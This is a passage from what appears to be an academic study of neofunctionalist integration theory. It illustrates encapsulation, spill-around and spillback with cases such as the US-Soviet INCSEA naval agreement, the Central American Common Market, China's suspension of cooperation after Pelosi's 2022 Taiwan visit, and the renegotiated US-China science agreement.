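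Behaviour under strain is better evidence. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo records no serious incidents between them. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review meeting "and those practices stopped". When the Soviets complained about the way American fighters closed in on their bombers, he said, the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman had an interest in praising his own service's agreement, but he was otherwise unsympathetic to arms control with Moscow, and he cited concessions by both sides.

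### The reviews after Afghanistan and after the Korean airliner

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was the first serious test of the reviews. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement near the *Harlan County*, a landing ship they had sent to observe exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the Navy considered postponing the May review, and that Pentagon officials had already thought about moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to deal with this kind of complaint. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow for the review.

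The United States reduced the hospitality instead. The Americans declined lavish excursions outside Moscow, which annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued in this plainer form under Ronald Reagan. The visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks remained cordial.

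On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 west of Sakhalin Island, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the INCSEA channel and the interference stopped. An American participant in the 1984 review told Winkler that the Soviets discussed their conduct openly there and did everything they could to save the agreement.

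The 1985 review did not take place as planned. In March a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American army major, Arthur Nicholson. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, responded by dropping all social events from the coming review, and the Soviets pulled out. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, complained that he had acted over the Navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state. The damage was limited, because the rules stayed in force and the meetings later resumed. But a killing unrelated to ships had stopped a meeting that had survived complaints about the ships themselves, so the arrangement's insulation from other disputes evidently depends on senior officials leaving it alone.

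Both navies wanted to keep the agreement, but for different reasons. Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought his side saw the agreement as technical while the Soviet navy saw it as political. The Soviet navy had long ranked low among the country's armed services, and INCSEA made it the only one with a direct relationship to its American counterpart, a status it would have lost by leaving. The Americans would mainly have faced the problem Cifrino identified, having to renegotiate the whole text with a worse-tempered partner. These losses were small compared with those of leaving a common market, but keeping the agreement required little of either navy.

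### What Washington refused to add

The Soviets wanted INCSEA to do more from the beginning, so satisfaction with its terms cannot explain why it stayed narrow. They asked for fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, partly because these would hinder their intelligence gathering and partly because they might set an awkward precedent for law of the sea negotiations. The Soviets signed without them and raised the matter again at later reviews. Some of the American participants eventually told Winkler that the request had probably been harmless. A Soviet officer had explained during the talks that his navy was giving new missile ships to captains in their early thirties and worried about their judgement. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, found a Russian admiral complaining about the lack of fixed distances in 2016, and the US Navy still opposed to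 them.

American negotiators also kept out any rules for encounters between submarines.

From 1986 Moscow asked for much more. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy, 1991), a RAND study for the Pentagon, lists the proposals, which included limits on naval exercises, withdrawal of both fleets from certain seas, nuclear-free zones, and sanctuaries where nobody could hunt submarines. In March 1989 the Soviets put a shorter list to a 35-nation conference in Vienna. It included a multilateral agreement on incidents in the seas and airspace around Europe, which was close to what the two navies already had.

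The United States consistently refused. It argued that equal limits on navies would hurt it more than the Soviet Union, because two oceans separate it from its allies. Lacy thought that some of the ideas, such as exchanging data and giving notice of exercises, were harmless or slightly useful. But agreeing to these might lead to the rest, and the Soviets had given no sign of where they would stop. Hoffmann had expected governments to protect their core interests; here the United States refused even minor measures because of what might follow. It kept INCSEA confined to its task mainly to protect its own freedom of movement, and any benefit to the agreement was incidental.

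Pedrozo's case against a Chinese version of INCSEA also suggests that two governments can confine cooperation to a technical task only if they agree on what the task is and include the people who perform it. He argues that the Americans and the Soviets at least agreed that warships should be free to sail the oceans, whereas the United States and China disagree about what foreign warships may do off China's coast. Between 2005 and 2009, most Chinese harassment came from civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

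### The space station after 2022

The International Space Station is a harder case. Fifteen governments, including the American and the Russian, agreed on its present form in 1998, and crews have lived on it continuously since November 2000. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the head of the Russian space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, publicly asked who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if the West blocked cooperation. His successor announced that July that Russia would leave after 2024, but it stayed. The American and Russian space agencies signed an agreement to fly each other's crew members. An American flew on a Russian Soyuz in September 2022, and a Russian flew on an American capsule in October. In 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028.

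On its face, this is pure encapsulation. The station came through the worst crisis in relations since the Cold War with only marginal changes, and the partnership did not spread, since Russia had already chosen to plan its Moon base with China. The United States also deliberately insulated the partnership. When it imposed new export controls on Russia in February 2022, NASA said they would still allow civil cooperation in space.

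The partners also had little choice but to keep cooperating. Russian engines provided most of the thrust that kept the station at its proper altitude, while the American side supplied much of the electricity, including power for the Russian modules. Its builders had not designed the two halves to fly separately. A government that withdrew would have endangered its own astronauts and a station that had taken decades to build.

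Other projects help separate the two explanations. In 2022 the European Space Agency ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia, Russia stopped launching Soyuz rockets from French Guiana, and German scientists switched off their telescope aboard a Russian spacecraft. These projects were also technical, run by many of the same kinds of specialists, and just as remote from the war, but they had no crew in orbit whose safety depended on both sides. The comparison is imperfect, because European governments made most of these decisions and might have been stricter than Washington anyway. Still, it suggests that dependence did more than insulation to preserve cooperation on the station.

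A better test is under way, because American dependence on Russian engines to raise the station's orbit has been falling. A Cygnus cargo ship raised the orbit in June 2022, and a SpaceX Dragon did so in November 2024. If insulation holds the partnership together, the partnership should outlast the need for Russian engines. If dependence holds it together, it should become more fragile as American spacecraft take over this work, even though the rules have not changed.

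INCSEA is therefore the more instructive case for rivals. Either navy could have left the agreement and still operated all its ships. The cooperation survived because both navies wanted to avoid accidents and valued the arrangement, and because politicians mostly left it alone.

### Is confinement a failure?

Encapsulation is a disappointment for anyone who hoped, like Mitrany or the early Haas, that technical cooperation would build peace. INCSEA made the naval rivalry safer but did not reduce it. Lehman praised the agreement in 1983 while building a fleet of almost 600 ships to confront the Soviet navy, and he saw no contradiction. One could even argue that such agreements make it easier to live with a rivalry that governments ought to be ending. Lacy was almost as critical of naval confidence-building in general, judging the measures on offer to be either manageable but marginal, or unmanageable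 and unacceptable.

Confinement also left gaps in which collisions continued. INCSEA covers only the high seas, and in February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own and where the Americans were asserting a right of passage. The agreement does not cover submarines either, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993.

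Winkler takes the opposite view. Writing three months into the war in Ukraine, he argued that the negotiators had designed INCSEA for such times, to stop one captain's mistake from looking like an act of war. On this reasoning, the agreement is most valuable when relations are at their worst, and it has to be narrow to survive them. The *Los Angeles Times* similarly argued in 1985 that odious Soviet behaviour did not remove America's own need for the contact.

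The history supports this side of the argument, at least for rivals. Politics is known to have stopped only one review in the 1980s, and that happened because a minister tied the review to something else. If the agreement had also covered exercises, bases and nuclear weapons, as Moscow later wanted, there would have been many more things to tie it to. The critics are right that INCSEA did not end the Cold War, but that was not its purpose, and two navies carrying nuclear weapons had good reason to want fewer collisions in the meantime. The critics' complaint is stronger where a narrow agreement replaces a wider one that governments could have reached. There is little sign of that in the naval case, since the United States was refusing the wider proposals on their merits.

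The separation was also less complete than either side of the dispute tends to assume. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, reports that INCSEA became the only direct contact between the two militaries as relations soured in the early 1980s, and that the officers used it to discuss other matters of concern. An arrangement can thus stay formally confined to its task while its meetings serve some wider diplomatic purpose, and perhaps they can do so only because that purpose is not on the agenda.

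### Telling it from slow spillover

Encapsulation and delayed spillover look the same for years at a time. Schmitter could rule out encapsulation in Europe only because he knew what had followed each long standstill.

The best time to test whether a running arrangement is encapsulated is when relations between its members improve. During hostility, an arrangement may stay the same either because its members are satisfied with it or because they want to expand it but can't. If hostility was holding it back, it should start to expand when relations improve. Relations improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, yet the United States still rejected fixed distances and nearly every other proposed addition to INCSEA, which is strong evidence of encapsulation. Records of who asked for what are also informative. If spillover is merely slow, those who press for more should win at least occasionally, but the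 Soviet navy pressed for fixed distances for decades without success.

A new agreement counts as spillover only if the old one helped produce it. In June 1989 the American and Soviet military chiefs signed an agreement to prevent dangerous military activities, which extended the idea of rules for close encounters from the navies to the armed forces in general. *Soviets Apologize for Firing Shell Near U.S. Plane*, a *Los Angeles Times* report from that autumn, mentions the agreement in its account of a gunnery accident that the navies were handling through the INCSEA channel. If the 1989 negotiators worked from the naval text, or if the naval reviews had persuaded the generals that they needed rules of their own, the agreement was spillover after a delay of seventeen years. If it came from Gorbachev's wish for better relations, the two governments might well have signed it without INCSEA.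 The timing fits both explanations. The link is clearer for the Black Sea ramming, which led the two governments to agree in 1989 on a common reading of the rules for passage through territorial waters, closing one of the gaps that INCSEA had left.

Other countries copied the agreement as well. By 1996 Russia had similar ones with eleven more states, including Britain, France and Japan. Schmitter's table does not record growth in the number of participants, and each new pair of navies took on the same narrow task. Neither the copies nor the agreements of 1989 created a common body with power over its members. At most, then, INCSEA led to a slow widening of scope with no gain in authority.

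## Spill-around: cooperation that spreads without deepening

Governments can widen their cooperation much faster than the two navies did without giving up any authority. This is spill-around, which Schmitter later described as the multiplication of specialised organisations that are independent of each other and "strictly intergovernmental". Governments take up new subjects and set up new meetings and bodies, but these cannot bind a member that disagrees.

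This description is narrower than his 1970 definition, which does not require separate bodies. If the imaginary river commission takes up fishing and navigation without gaining new powers, only the 1970 definition fits. If the three countries set up a separate fisheries council and navigation office, both fit.

Cooperation is probably harder to deepen when each field has its own separate body. A single commission can offer the upstream country better navigation in return for cleaner water, but a fisheries council can bargain only over fish. Haas counted on trades across related fields, and these require a body that covers more than one field.

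An arrangement with real authority can also spill around. If a customs union with a binding common tariff founds ten advisory councils, it expands its scope without raising its level of authority.

### Why governments choose it

Schmitter calls spill-around "a particularly attractive and easy strategy" because there are so many uncontroversial subjects on which to cooperate. Neighbouring countries can pool their research on crop diseases or standardise their road signs without alarming their parliaments. They have to fund an office, some specialists and their travel, and outsiders may pay part of the cost.

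Each new body also benefits the ministry that sends delegates, which gains foreign counterparts and a reason to ask for more staff, and the country that hosts the headquarters, which gains jobs and prestige. Schmitter notes that the smaller EU members insist on hosting their share of institutions. In Central America, the regional political organisation was based in San Salvador, the economic secretariat in Guatemala City, the development bank in Tegucigalpa and the institute of public administration in San José.

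New commitments give political leaders something to announce. In 1967 the presidents of the American states met at Punta del Este in Uruguay and promised a Latin American common market by 1985. Wionczek (1970), in *The Rise and the Decline of Latin American Economic Integration*, recounts that governments quietly shelved the promise. The existing free trade association had also gained a Council of Ministers to speed up its work, but the Council ran out of ideas after two meetings.

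Above all, governments avoid deciding what happens when one member opposes something most of the others want. A government can join many advisory councils without facing that question.

### The Central American Common Market

Schmitter developed the idea while studying Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Costa Rica. In 1967 he presented the case to American political scientists under a title that gave two possibilities, spillover or spill-around. The title of *Central American Integration* (1970) added a third, encapsulation.

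The five countries had founded a regional political organisation in 1951. They began to free trade among themselves with a treaty in Tegucigalpa in 1958, and a General Treaty in 1960 provided for a common market in nearly all goods by 1966. Wionczek, an economist in Mexico City, writes that for a long time it looked like the most successful common market in the underdeveloped world. Trade among the members, measured by imports, rose sevenfold, from $37 million in 1961 to $259 million in 1968. About two-thirds of it was in manufactured goods.

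As trade grew, the members set up a development bank, a monetary council, a clearing house for payments, an industrial research institute and a permanent secretariat that monitored whether they kept to the common rules. Wionczek thought these agencies worked fairly efficiently. But the governments found it very difficult to coordinate their main economic policies, especially on where to put new industries and how to treat foreign investors, decisions that would have produced clear winners and losers.

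The General Treaty let any economic minister insist on a veto. Its Executive Council could decide by majority, but disputed matters went up to the economic ministers, who had to agree unanimously before they could settle a question by majority vote.

The growth of the 1960s fits spill-around because cooperation spread from tariffs to lending, payments and research, while the governments' obligations to one another remained roughly what they had been in 1960. However, the General Treaty had itself replaced a much looser commitment, so someone who compares 1958 with 1968 could make a case for spillover.

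Looking back in 2002, Schmitter explained why growth of this kind was the most one could expect outside Western Europe. The conditions that favour integration were so weak there, and changed at such different speeds, that they never generated enough momentum to raise scope and level together. He said he had drawn this conclusion from his research in Central America and on the Latin American free trade association.

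Wionczek's figures show that trade grew very quickly, but the benefits were small and unevenly spread. He cites independent estimates that the common market contributed only about one percentage point of the region's 7 percent annual growth between 1961 and 1966. Many of the new factories only added what he called a "final touch". Goods that had once been imported finished now arrived in parts, went through a last stage of processing (in a few extreme cases just bottling or packing) and were then exported within the region as Central American manufactures. The sevenfold increase in trade therefore overstates how far the five economies had integrated.

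Most of these factories went to Guatemala and El Salvador, followed by Costa Rica. Honduras and Nicaragua bought the expensive products but could sell little in return, because the members had not managed to liberalize trade in farm goods. Both asked for special concessions, as Schmitter's model would predict for moderately dissatisfied members.

From 1966 the region also had trouble paying for its imports from the rest of the world. The members tried to respond with a surcharge on most of these imports and a common tax on luxuries, but Costa Rica objected for domestic political reasons. Then, in early 1969, Nicaragua imposed levies on goods from its partners without warning and in clear breach of the treaty, and no common body was able to stop it. It lifted the levies only after the others had ratified a set of pending agreements it wanted. The most important of these limited competition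 for foreign factories by equalising tax incentives.

There is also some support for encapsulation. Each agency kept to its task, with the bank lending and the clearing house settling payments. Scope grew only because there were more agencies. Spill-around can thus consist of many encapsulated bodies, and an observer who studies just one will probably miss it.

### The war of 1969

People had been moving from overcrowded El Salvador into the empty valleys of Honduras since the 1930s, most of them illegally. According to Wionczek, the integration bodies never discussed the movement of labour, because it was considered a political and security problem. In 1969 Honduras's military government turned to land reform to calm its own landless peasants. It wanted to spare local landowners, so it chose areas where Salvadoran squatters lived.

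The Salvadoran army invaded in July, but its advance soon stalled. The Organization of American States (OAS), to which the United States and most Latin American countries belonged, imposed an armistice, which border skirmishes frequently broke.

A decade of wide and shallow cooperation gave almost no protection against war. El Salvador was among the main winners from the common market, and its industry relied heavily on sales to its neighbours, yet it attacked one of them. Less than a year later, Wionczek reported that most of the Salvadoran economy was paralysed. The regional meetings also gave little warning, since the war surprised practically everyone, though apparently not Washington. The OAS and the governments of Guatemala, Nicaragua and Costa Rica tried to mediate, rather than the market's agencies.

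The cooperation itself also suffered badly. The two belligerents stopped trading, and Honduras closed its territory to goods passing between El Salvador and the two members to the south. Most of the common market's agencies almost stopped working, because they could do little without the consent of two governments that were no longer cooperating. Many were still paralysed almost a year later.

According to Mariscal's *Dinamica historica y crisis de la integracion centroamericana*, Honduras withdrew from the General Treaty in disappointment when it issued Decree 97 in December 1970. Honduras had complained for years before the war that it was paying for its neighbours' factories, so the war probably hastened the withdrawal but was not its only cause.

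A few years later the two countries tried to make peace through a single general treaty. Mariscal lists free transit, diplomatic relations, the border, human rights, outstanding claims and the common market among its subjects. The negotiators met in Mexico and had three months to reach agreement. Positions gradually hardened and the talks failed. By the end of the year people feared a second war, but it did not come. Including the common market in the same treaty as the border may have been unavoidable, but it meant that trade had to wait until the most difficult subjects were settled.

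The war may not count against Schmitter's theory, since the two countries were not fighting over integration, but that is little excuse for the arrangement. The movement of workers is a normal subject for a common market, and the six members of the EEC had included it in the Treaty of Rome, but the Central American governments left it out because it was sensitive. This is a general weakness of spill-around. If governments choose subjects because few people object to them, even a long list will tend to omit the dispute that might lead to war.

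One war is limited evidence. Nobody knows how many smaller quarrels the regional bodies may have helped settle, and the common market did recover. In the worst years, when governments were preoccupied with economic and political crises, the market was kept from collapsing mainly by firms that depended on it to stay in operation. By 1998 nearly all goods made in the region could again cross its borders duty-free. Firms' dependence on regional trade seems to explain this better than the number of regional agencies does.

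### Has anyone accepted a decision it opposed?

Spill-around can be mistaken for spillover because both bring more meetings, more staff and longer communiqués. The people who work in the new bodies also have an incentive to call it progress. When the Latin American schemes ran into trouble in the late 1960s, spokesmen for their secretariats described the difficulties as "growing pains".

A better test is whether any member has carried out a decision that it opposed. An arrangement has authority if a government that loses a vote changes its law anyway, but it has very little if every decision has to wait until all members agree, however many subjects it covers. Central America did badly on this test in the late 1960s. Costa Rica resisted the luxury tax, and Nicaragua ended its levies only when it had got what it wanted. The other members ratified agreements that they had been putting off,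 but under pressure from a neighbour's levies rather than on the orders of a common body.

The test can mislead in both directions. A body may never overrule anyone because member governments that expect to lose give way early, so one should also look for proposals they dropped for that reason. A government may also accept an unwelcome decision because a stronger partner threatens it, which shows the partner's power rather than the arrangement's authority.

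The number of organisations also does not show whether cooperation has spilled around or spilled over. Schmitter observes that European governments are wary of giving the Commission too much, so they spread new tasks over many agencies and committees. The early neofunctionalists were wrong to assume that the Commission would collect all the new powers. But many of these other bodies help make binding decisions, so an increase in their number is compatible with spillover.

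Distinguishing spill-around from muddle-about, in which the agenda grows while authority falls, requires a different check. The test is what the members could decide together before the new subjects were added. If they never had any common authority, it could not have fallen, and the growth is spill-around.

The Latin American free trade association, which Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and four smaller countries founded in 1960, shows the difference. Wionczek reports that during the 1960s it added a Council of Ministers and some cooperation on payments and shipping. In December 1969 its eleven members signed a protocol that postponed the free trade area from 1973 to 1980 and reduced each country's required annual tariff cut from 8 percent to 2.9 percent. They had widened their activities but loosened their main obligation, which is muddle-about. Central America before the war had no comparable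 loosening. The free trade association's obligation loosened less in practice than on paper, because its members were already behind the original schedule.

### Does breadth prepare depth?

Defenders of wide and shallow cooperation do not have to claim that the new bodies are powerful. They can argue that breadth comes first and authority later:

1. Every new subject brings more officials and experts from the member countries into regular contact.
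2. Regular contact creates habits of working together and a shared view of the problems.
3. People with these habits notice when recommendations are not enough and begin to ask for common rules.
4. Governments grant the rules, because by then they trust the people involved and would lose something if the cooperation failed.

The first premise is nearly always true, although in a small country the same few economists may sit on all the councils. Each new council then adds fewer contacts than its membership list suggests and takes its members' time away from the older ones.

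Lindberg's work on the national civil servants who got used to looking for European solutions gives some support to the second. But those civil servants were preparing decisions that would bind their governments, so they had a reason to take each other's problems seriously. Delegates to an advisory council can be friendly for years without having to find out where they disagree. Contact can also cause the envy that Schmitter described.

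The third premise is the weakest. Spillover depends on the side effects of earlier joint decisions, and a recommendation produces no side effects if nobody follows it. Schmitter concedes that his model may never predict much about arrangements whose decisions are too limited or ineffectual to change anything in the member countries. He also expects regional officials to promote new policies more actively when their institutions already have wide scope and high authority, and spill-around provides only the scope. In Central America, pressure for common rules came from the trade in goods, where the members had made binding commitments, not from the research institute or the monetary council.

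Fourth, governments may treat the new bodies as a substitute for commitment. A minister facing demands for action can point to a council that is already studying the matter. In 1977, after 25 years of regional organisations, the Central American governments still wanted to take part in every stage of a regional decision and had little or no wish to give up control. They had also become reluctant to extend integration to new fields such as social policy, so its scope had stopped growing.

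Europe provides the best evidence for the defenders. In the mid-1970s the interior ministers of the European Community began to meet informally about terrorism as the Trevi group, outside the treaties and with no power to bind each other. Their work spread to football violence, drugs and organised crime, which at the time was clearly spill-around. The Maastricht Treaty gave the cooperation a formal place in the new European Union in 1993, and since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 governments have decided most questions of police and criminal justice by majority vote, under the supervision of the European court.

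All four premises may well have held in this case, but the process took more than thirty years, and the authority the ministers eventually accepted already existed. The Community had a court, a Commission and a practice of majority voting, and governments could bring police cooperation under them one step at a time. The Central American councils had no such institutions alongside them. Spreading cooperation to new areas is therefore most likely to lead to deeper cooperation where joint institutions already have some authority, and governments that begin with only talks have much less reason to expect it.

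## Spillback: cooperation that retreats

Governments seldom abolish cooperation in one step. They may stop enforcing a rule, drop a subject, cancel a meeting or leave altogether, and neofunctionalists never agreed on which of these to call spillback. Two definitions appeared in 1970. In Schmitter's typology, spillback requires both scope and level to fall. Lindberg and Scheingold, in *Europe's Would-Be Polity*, started with members' withdrawal from a set of specific obligations, after which they no longer regularly obey or enforce the rules. They expected the scope of common action and the capacity of the institutions to decline as well.

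### What counts as spillback

Britain joined the European exchange rate mechanism in October 1990, agreeing to keep the pound within set limits against other members' currencies, and left on 16 September 1992 after a day of heavy selling. For Lindberg and Scheingold this would be spillback, since a member withdrew from a specific obligation. Schmitter's definition excludes it because European cooperation as a whole was growing in both scope and level. The member states had signed the Maastricht Treaty that February, and Britain ratified it the following year, though with a right to stay out of the single currency.

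Other retreats count as spillback only under Schmitter's definition. Suppose two rivals hold regular talks on air pollution but never promised to. If one stops attending, they cooperate on one fewer subject and the level of cooperation on it falls to zero, which is spillback in Schmitter's sense. Lindberg and Scheingold's definition excludes this case because neither side had an obligation to break. Much of the cooperation between rivals involves no obligation, so Schmitter's definition suits it better. Lindberg and Scheingold's is better for identifying quiet disobedience in a body with many rules, such as the refusal of European finance ministers in 2003 to act against France and Germany for exceeding the limit on budget deficits.

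Neither definition specifies how far the retreat has gone. In a suspension, members stop an activity but keep the arrangement, and whoever stopped it can start it again. France did this in the empty chair crisis when it withdrew its representatives from the Council of Ministers and later sent them back. In a narrowing, members remove some subjects from the arrangement and cannot restore them without a new bargain. In a collapse, the arrangement itself stops working, and members have to rebuild it. Much of the Central American market stopped working after the war of 1969.

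A suspension can look like a permanent exit on the day it happens. Britain announced in 1992 that it was suspending its membership of the exchange rate mechanism, and Italy suspended its own within hours. Italy returned in 1996, but Britain never did.

Vollaard (2019), in *Disintegration à la Brexit is and remains the exception*, calls such cases partial exits and finds them throughout the history of European integration. France left an earlier currency arrangement twice in the 1970s, and member states put up new non-tariff barriers against each other's goods in the same decade. He also borrows political scientist Douglas Webber's distinction between the loss of policy areas, members and powers. Schmitter's scope and level correspond to policy areas and powers, but he has no term for the loss of members.

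Vollaard judges disintegration by whether a system can still keep its members inside, so he does not count every return of powers to national governments as disintegration. If a common body gives up a task that everyone resents, its members may become less inclined to leave. Narrowing can therefore be a way to prevent collapse. The same logic applies to retrench, where members drop subjects and strengthen what remains.

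### How cooperation comes to retreat

A technical programme meets little opposition while few people have heard of it. Then it affects people who never asked for it, or a politician makes it a symbol of a larger grievance. More people pay attention, and the argument moves from costs and benefits to national identity. The experts who run the programme cannot settle that argument, especially if its opponents distrust experts. Eventually a minister finds it easier to end the programme than to defend it.

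Neofunctionalists were slow to see how far politicization could go. Niemann, Edwards and Jakobi (2020) note in *Still Not Yet Obsolete?* that Schmitter had become more cautious about politicization by 1970, but he thought the normal result would be encapsulation. Lindberg and Scheingold warned that the Community's friendly climate might turn hostile if the wider public did not find the Community relevant and responsive, though not in the next few years. In 2002 Schmitter conceded that politicization had come later than it should have and had proved "more anti- than pro-integration".

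Retreat can also begin with a change in who benefits, as when one member grows faster or learns more from the other. If the member that feels cheated cannot get better terms, it compares what it still gains with what it would lose by leaving. Schmitter expected spillback from a member that is very sensitive to unequal returns and has little involvement in cross-border groups, little common identity and little prestige at stake. Vollaard thinks compensation can keep such a member in, but works better for lost income than for a sense of cultural alienation.

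A change of leadership shortens this process. New leaders did not negotiate the bargain, get little credit for its benefits, and may have won office by attacking it. Schmitter listed changes in ruling elites, and in the coalitions behind them, among the things that can reverse agreements. But once in office, leaders also learn what they would lose by leaving. Vollaard recalls that France's new Socialist government considered leaving the European monetary arrangements in 1981. In 1983, with the franc under pressure, it decided to stay. New leaders are more likely to leave when they would lose little by doing so.

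In all three of these routes somebody objects to the cooperation itself. A government may also cut cooperation it has no complaint about, as a penalty in some other quarrel:

1. A dispute breaks out over something far more important to one government than the cooperation.
2. That government wants to punish the other without fighting or damaging its own economy.
3. It picks cooperation that the other side values more than it does and that it can stop without anyone's consent.
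4. It announces the cut publicly, because a penalty that nobody notices sends no signal.
5. It then asks for something in return for resuming, since resuming for nothing would suggest that the penalty had failed.

Neofunctionalists expected useful cooperation to be safe because members would not want to lose it. But cutting cooperation works as a penalty only if the other side will miss it, so its usefulness can also make it a target. Schmitter, too, expected the most important tensions to come from cooperation itself.

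### Beijing's measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims the island and regards such visits as support for Taiwanese independence. On 5 August, during large military exercises around Taiwan, the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight measures, cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other fields.

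| Channel | Measure | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | Video call in September 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | Meeting in Washington, January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | Meeting in Hawaii, April 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | Resumed after the leaders met in November 2022 |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | New working group, January 2024 |
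| Return of illegal migrants | Suspended | Large charter flight, June 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No clear date |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | No clear date |

American and Chinese officials had complaints about each of these programmes, but none of them had caused the crisis. Beijing was punishing a visit that had nothing to do with narcotics or the climate. It left trade alone, and a cut there would have hurt China too. The choice of military talks fits the third step above, because Washington had long wanted more of them than Beijing did. Chinese officers suspected that safety talks made it easier for American ships and aircraft to keep operating close to China's coast.

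Whether cooperation had been officially "suspended" or "cancelled" was a poor guide to when it would resume. The suspended climate talks returned within a few months, but the suspended work on narcotics resumed only about seventeen months after the announcement, in the same month as the cancelled defence policy talks. Relations had worsened again after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, which made a restoration unlikely that spring and summer. At their summit in California that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore both the narcotics work and the defence talks.

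The United States made a concession to regain China's cooperation on narcotics. In 2020 it had put a forensic institute of the Chinese police on a trade blacklist over the treatment of Uyghurs, and Beijing complained that this made joint work on drugs impossible. Washington took the institute off the list as the summit took place. Beijing had thus turned a programme that both countries described as a common interest into leverage.

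Most of this was suspension. Beijing cancelled the maritime safety meetings but did not renounce the 1998 agreement that provides for them, so the two militaries could resume them without negotiating a new text. The classification again depends on which dates are compared. Between July and August 2022 both scope and level fell, which is spillback by Schmitter's definition. At the end of 2024 cooperation covered most of the same subjects at about the same level as in July 2022, so a comparison of those two dates would make the whole episode encapsulation. Lindberg and Scheingold's definition of spillback fits less well even in August 2022, because many of the channels were talks that neither side had a firm duty to hold.

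The gap was risky despite the later recovery. For well over a year, the two militaries had far fewer ways to discuss close encounters, which continued at sea and in the air. A table that compares only the beginning and the end omits this period, when an accident would have been hardest to manage.

### The science and technology agreement

The US–China Science and Technology Agreement was not among the eight measures. It retreated anyway, more slowly and from the American side.

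Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China science and technology agreement in Washington on 31 January 1979, thirty days after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. It set up a joint commission and gave government agencies a framework for their own projects in fields such as health, farming and physics. It provided no money and did not oblige either side to run any particular project. The two governments renewed it roughly every five years and added rules on intellectual property in 1991. One of its best-known results is a study from the 1990s in which American and Chinese health officials followed nearly 250,000 women and showed that folic acid prevents many serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

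In 1979 the United States had most of the science, while China sent students and served as a diplomatic partner against the Soviet Union. By the 2010s China was a scientific power and a rival, and American officials complained that the Chinese government restricted access to data and failed to protect foreign inventions. The benefits of cooperation had shifted, or at least many people in Washington believed so.

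The agreement, due to expire on 27 August 2023, then became politicized. That June, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, and other Republicans asked the State Department to let it lapse. To support their concerns about espionage, they cited a routine 2018 project in which the two countries' weather agencies had launched balloons to study the atmosphere, and reminded the department of the surveillance balloon that had recently crossed the United States. More than a thousand American academics signed a letter in favour of renewal.

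The Biden administration extended the agreement for six months, then for another six, while it negotiated new terms. On 27 August 2024 it lapsed. On 13 December the two governments signed a protocol that amended the agreement and extended it for five years, counted from the August date, so that on paper there was no gap. The main changes were these:

- The agreement covers only basic research between the two governments.
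- It leaves out critical and emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence and quantum computing.
- It has stronger provisions on intellectual property and on the safety of researchers.
- Each side has to be more open with data and share it on a reciprocal basis.
- There is a procedure for disputes, and a government can end the agreement if the other does not keep to it.

Scope clearly fell, but the written obligations on both governments became stricter. At least on paper, the protocol is therefore a case of retrench rather than spillback, which would require level to fall too. Lindberg and Scheingold might have seen spillback in the excluded fields, although the old agreement had contained few specific duties there to withdraw from.

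There is a good case against calling it retrench. The dispute procedure is still a negotiation between two governments, because no third party decides. The right to terminate also makes leaving easier, which Vollaard would count as a weakening of the system. If the governments never use the new procedure and share no more data than before, the agreement covers fewer subjects but its real level has stayed the same, a combination Schmitter did not name. However, the new rules are binding, and the old framework barely covered what happened when a partner withheld its data. Retrench is therefore the better description of the terms, though the agreement could still turn out to have only narrowed in practice.

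In this case, narrowing the agreement probably saved it. Its opponents had objected most strongly to research with military uses, and the administration took away their best argument by removing those fields. But the agreement no longer covered the technologies over which the two countries were competing hardest. The lapse did limited damage, since universities had never needed the agreement to work together, but agencies became reluctant to begin new projects while its future was uncertain.

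### Neofunctionalism as a theory of disintegration

Schmitter insisted in 2002 that any comprehensive theory of integration should also be a theory of disintegration. During the euro crisis, he and Lefkofridi tried to build one. They listed eight explicit and six implicit assumptions that neofunctionalists had made about a healthy process of integration. Among other things, members had to be democratic and compliance voluntary, trade among members had to grow without one country dominating it, the benefits had to be roughly even, poorer members had to catch up, and no group of states could lose on every issue.

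They then compared the explicit suppositions with data on the EU. One false supposition would make disintegration somewhat more likely, and many would make it much more likely. Trade among members had grown, and experts had played the leading role described in the theory. But Germany gained far more from trade than the others, and members' economies were diverging, with unemployment at 4.7 percent in Germany and 22.5 percent in Greece. Governments had also tolerated Germany and France breaking the budget rules, then treated weaker countries severely.

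This list of warning signs is sensible, but Schmitter and Lefkofridi allowed a false supposition to count either as evidence against neofunctionalism or as a sign that the EU might disintegrate, without a rule for deciding which. They also did not weight the signs, so a reader cannot tell whether uneven growth matters more than weak compliance.

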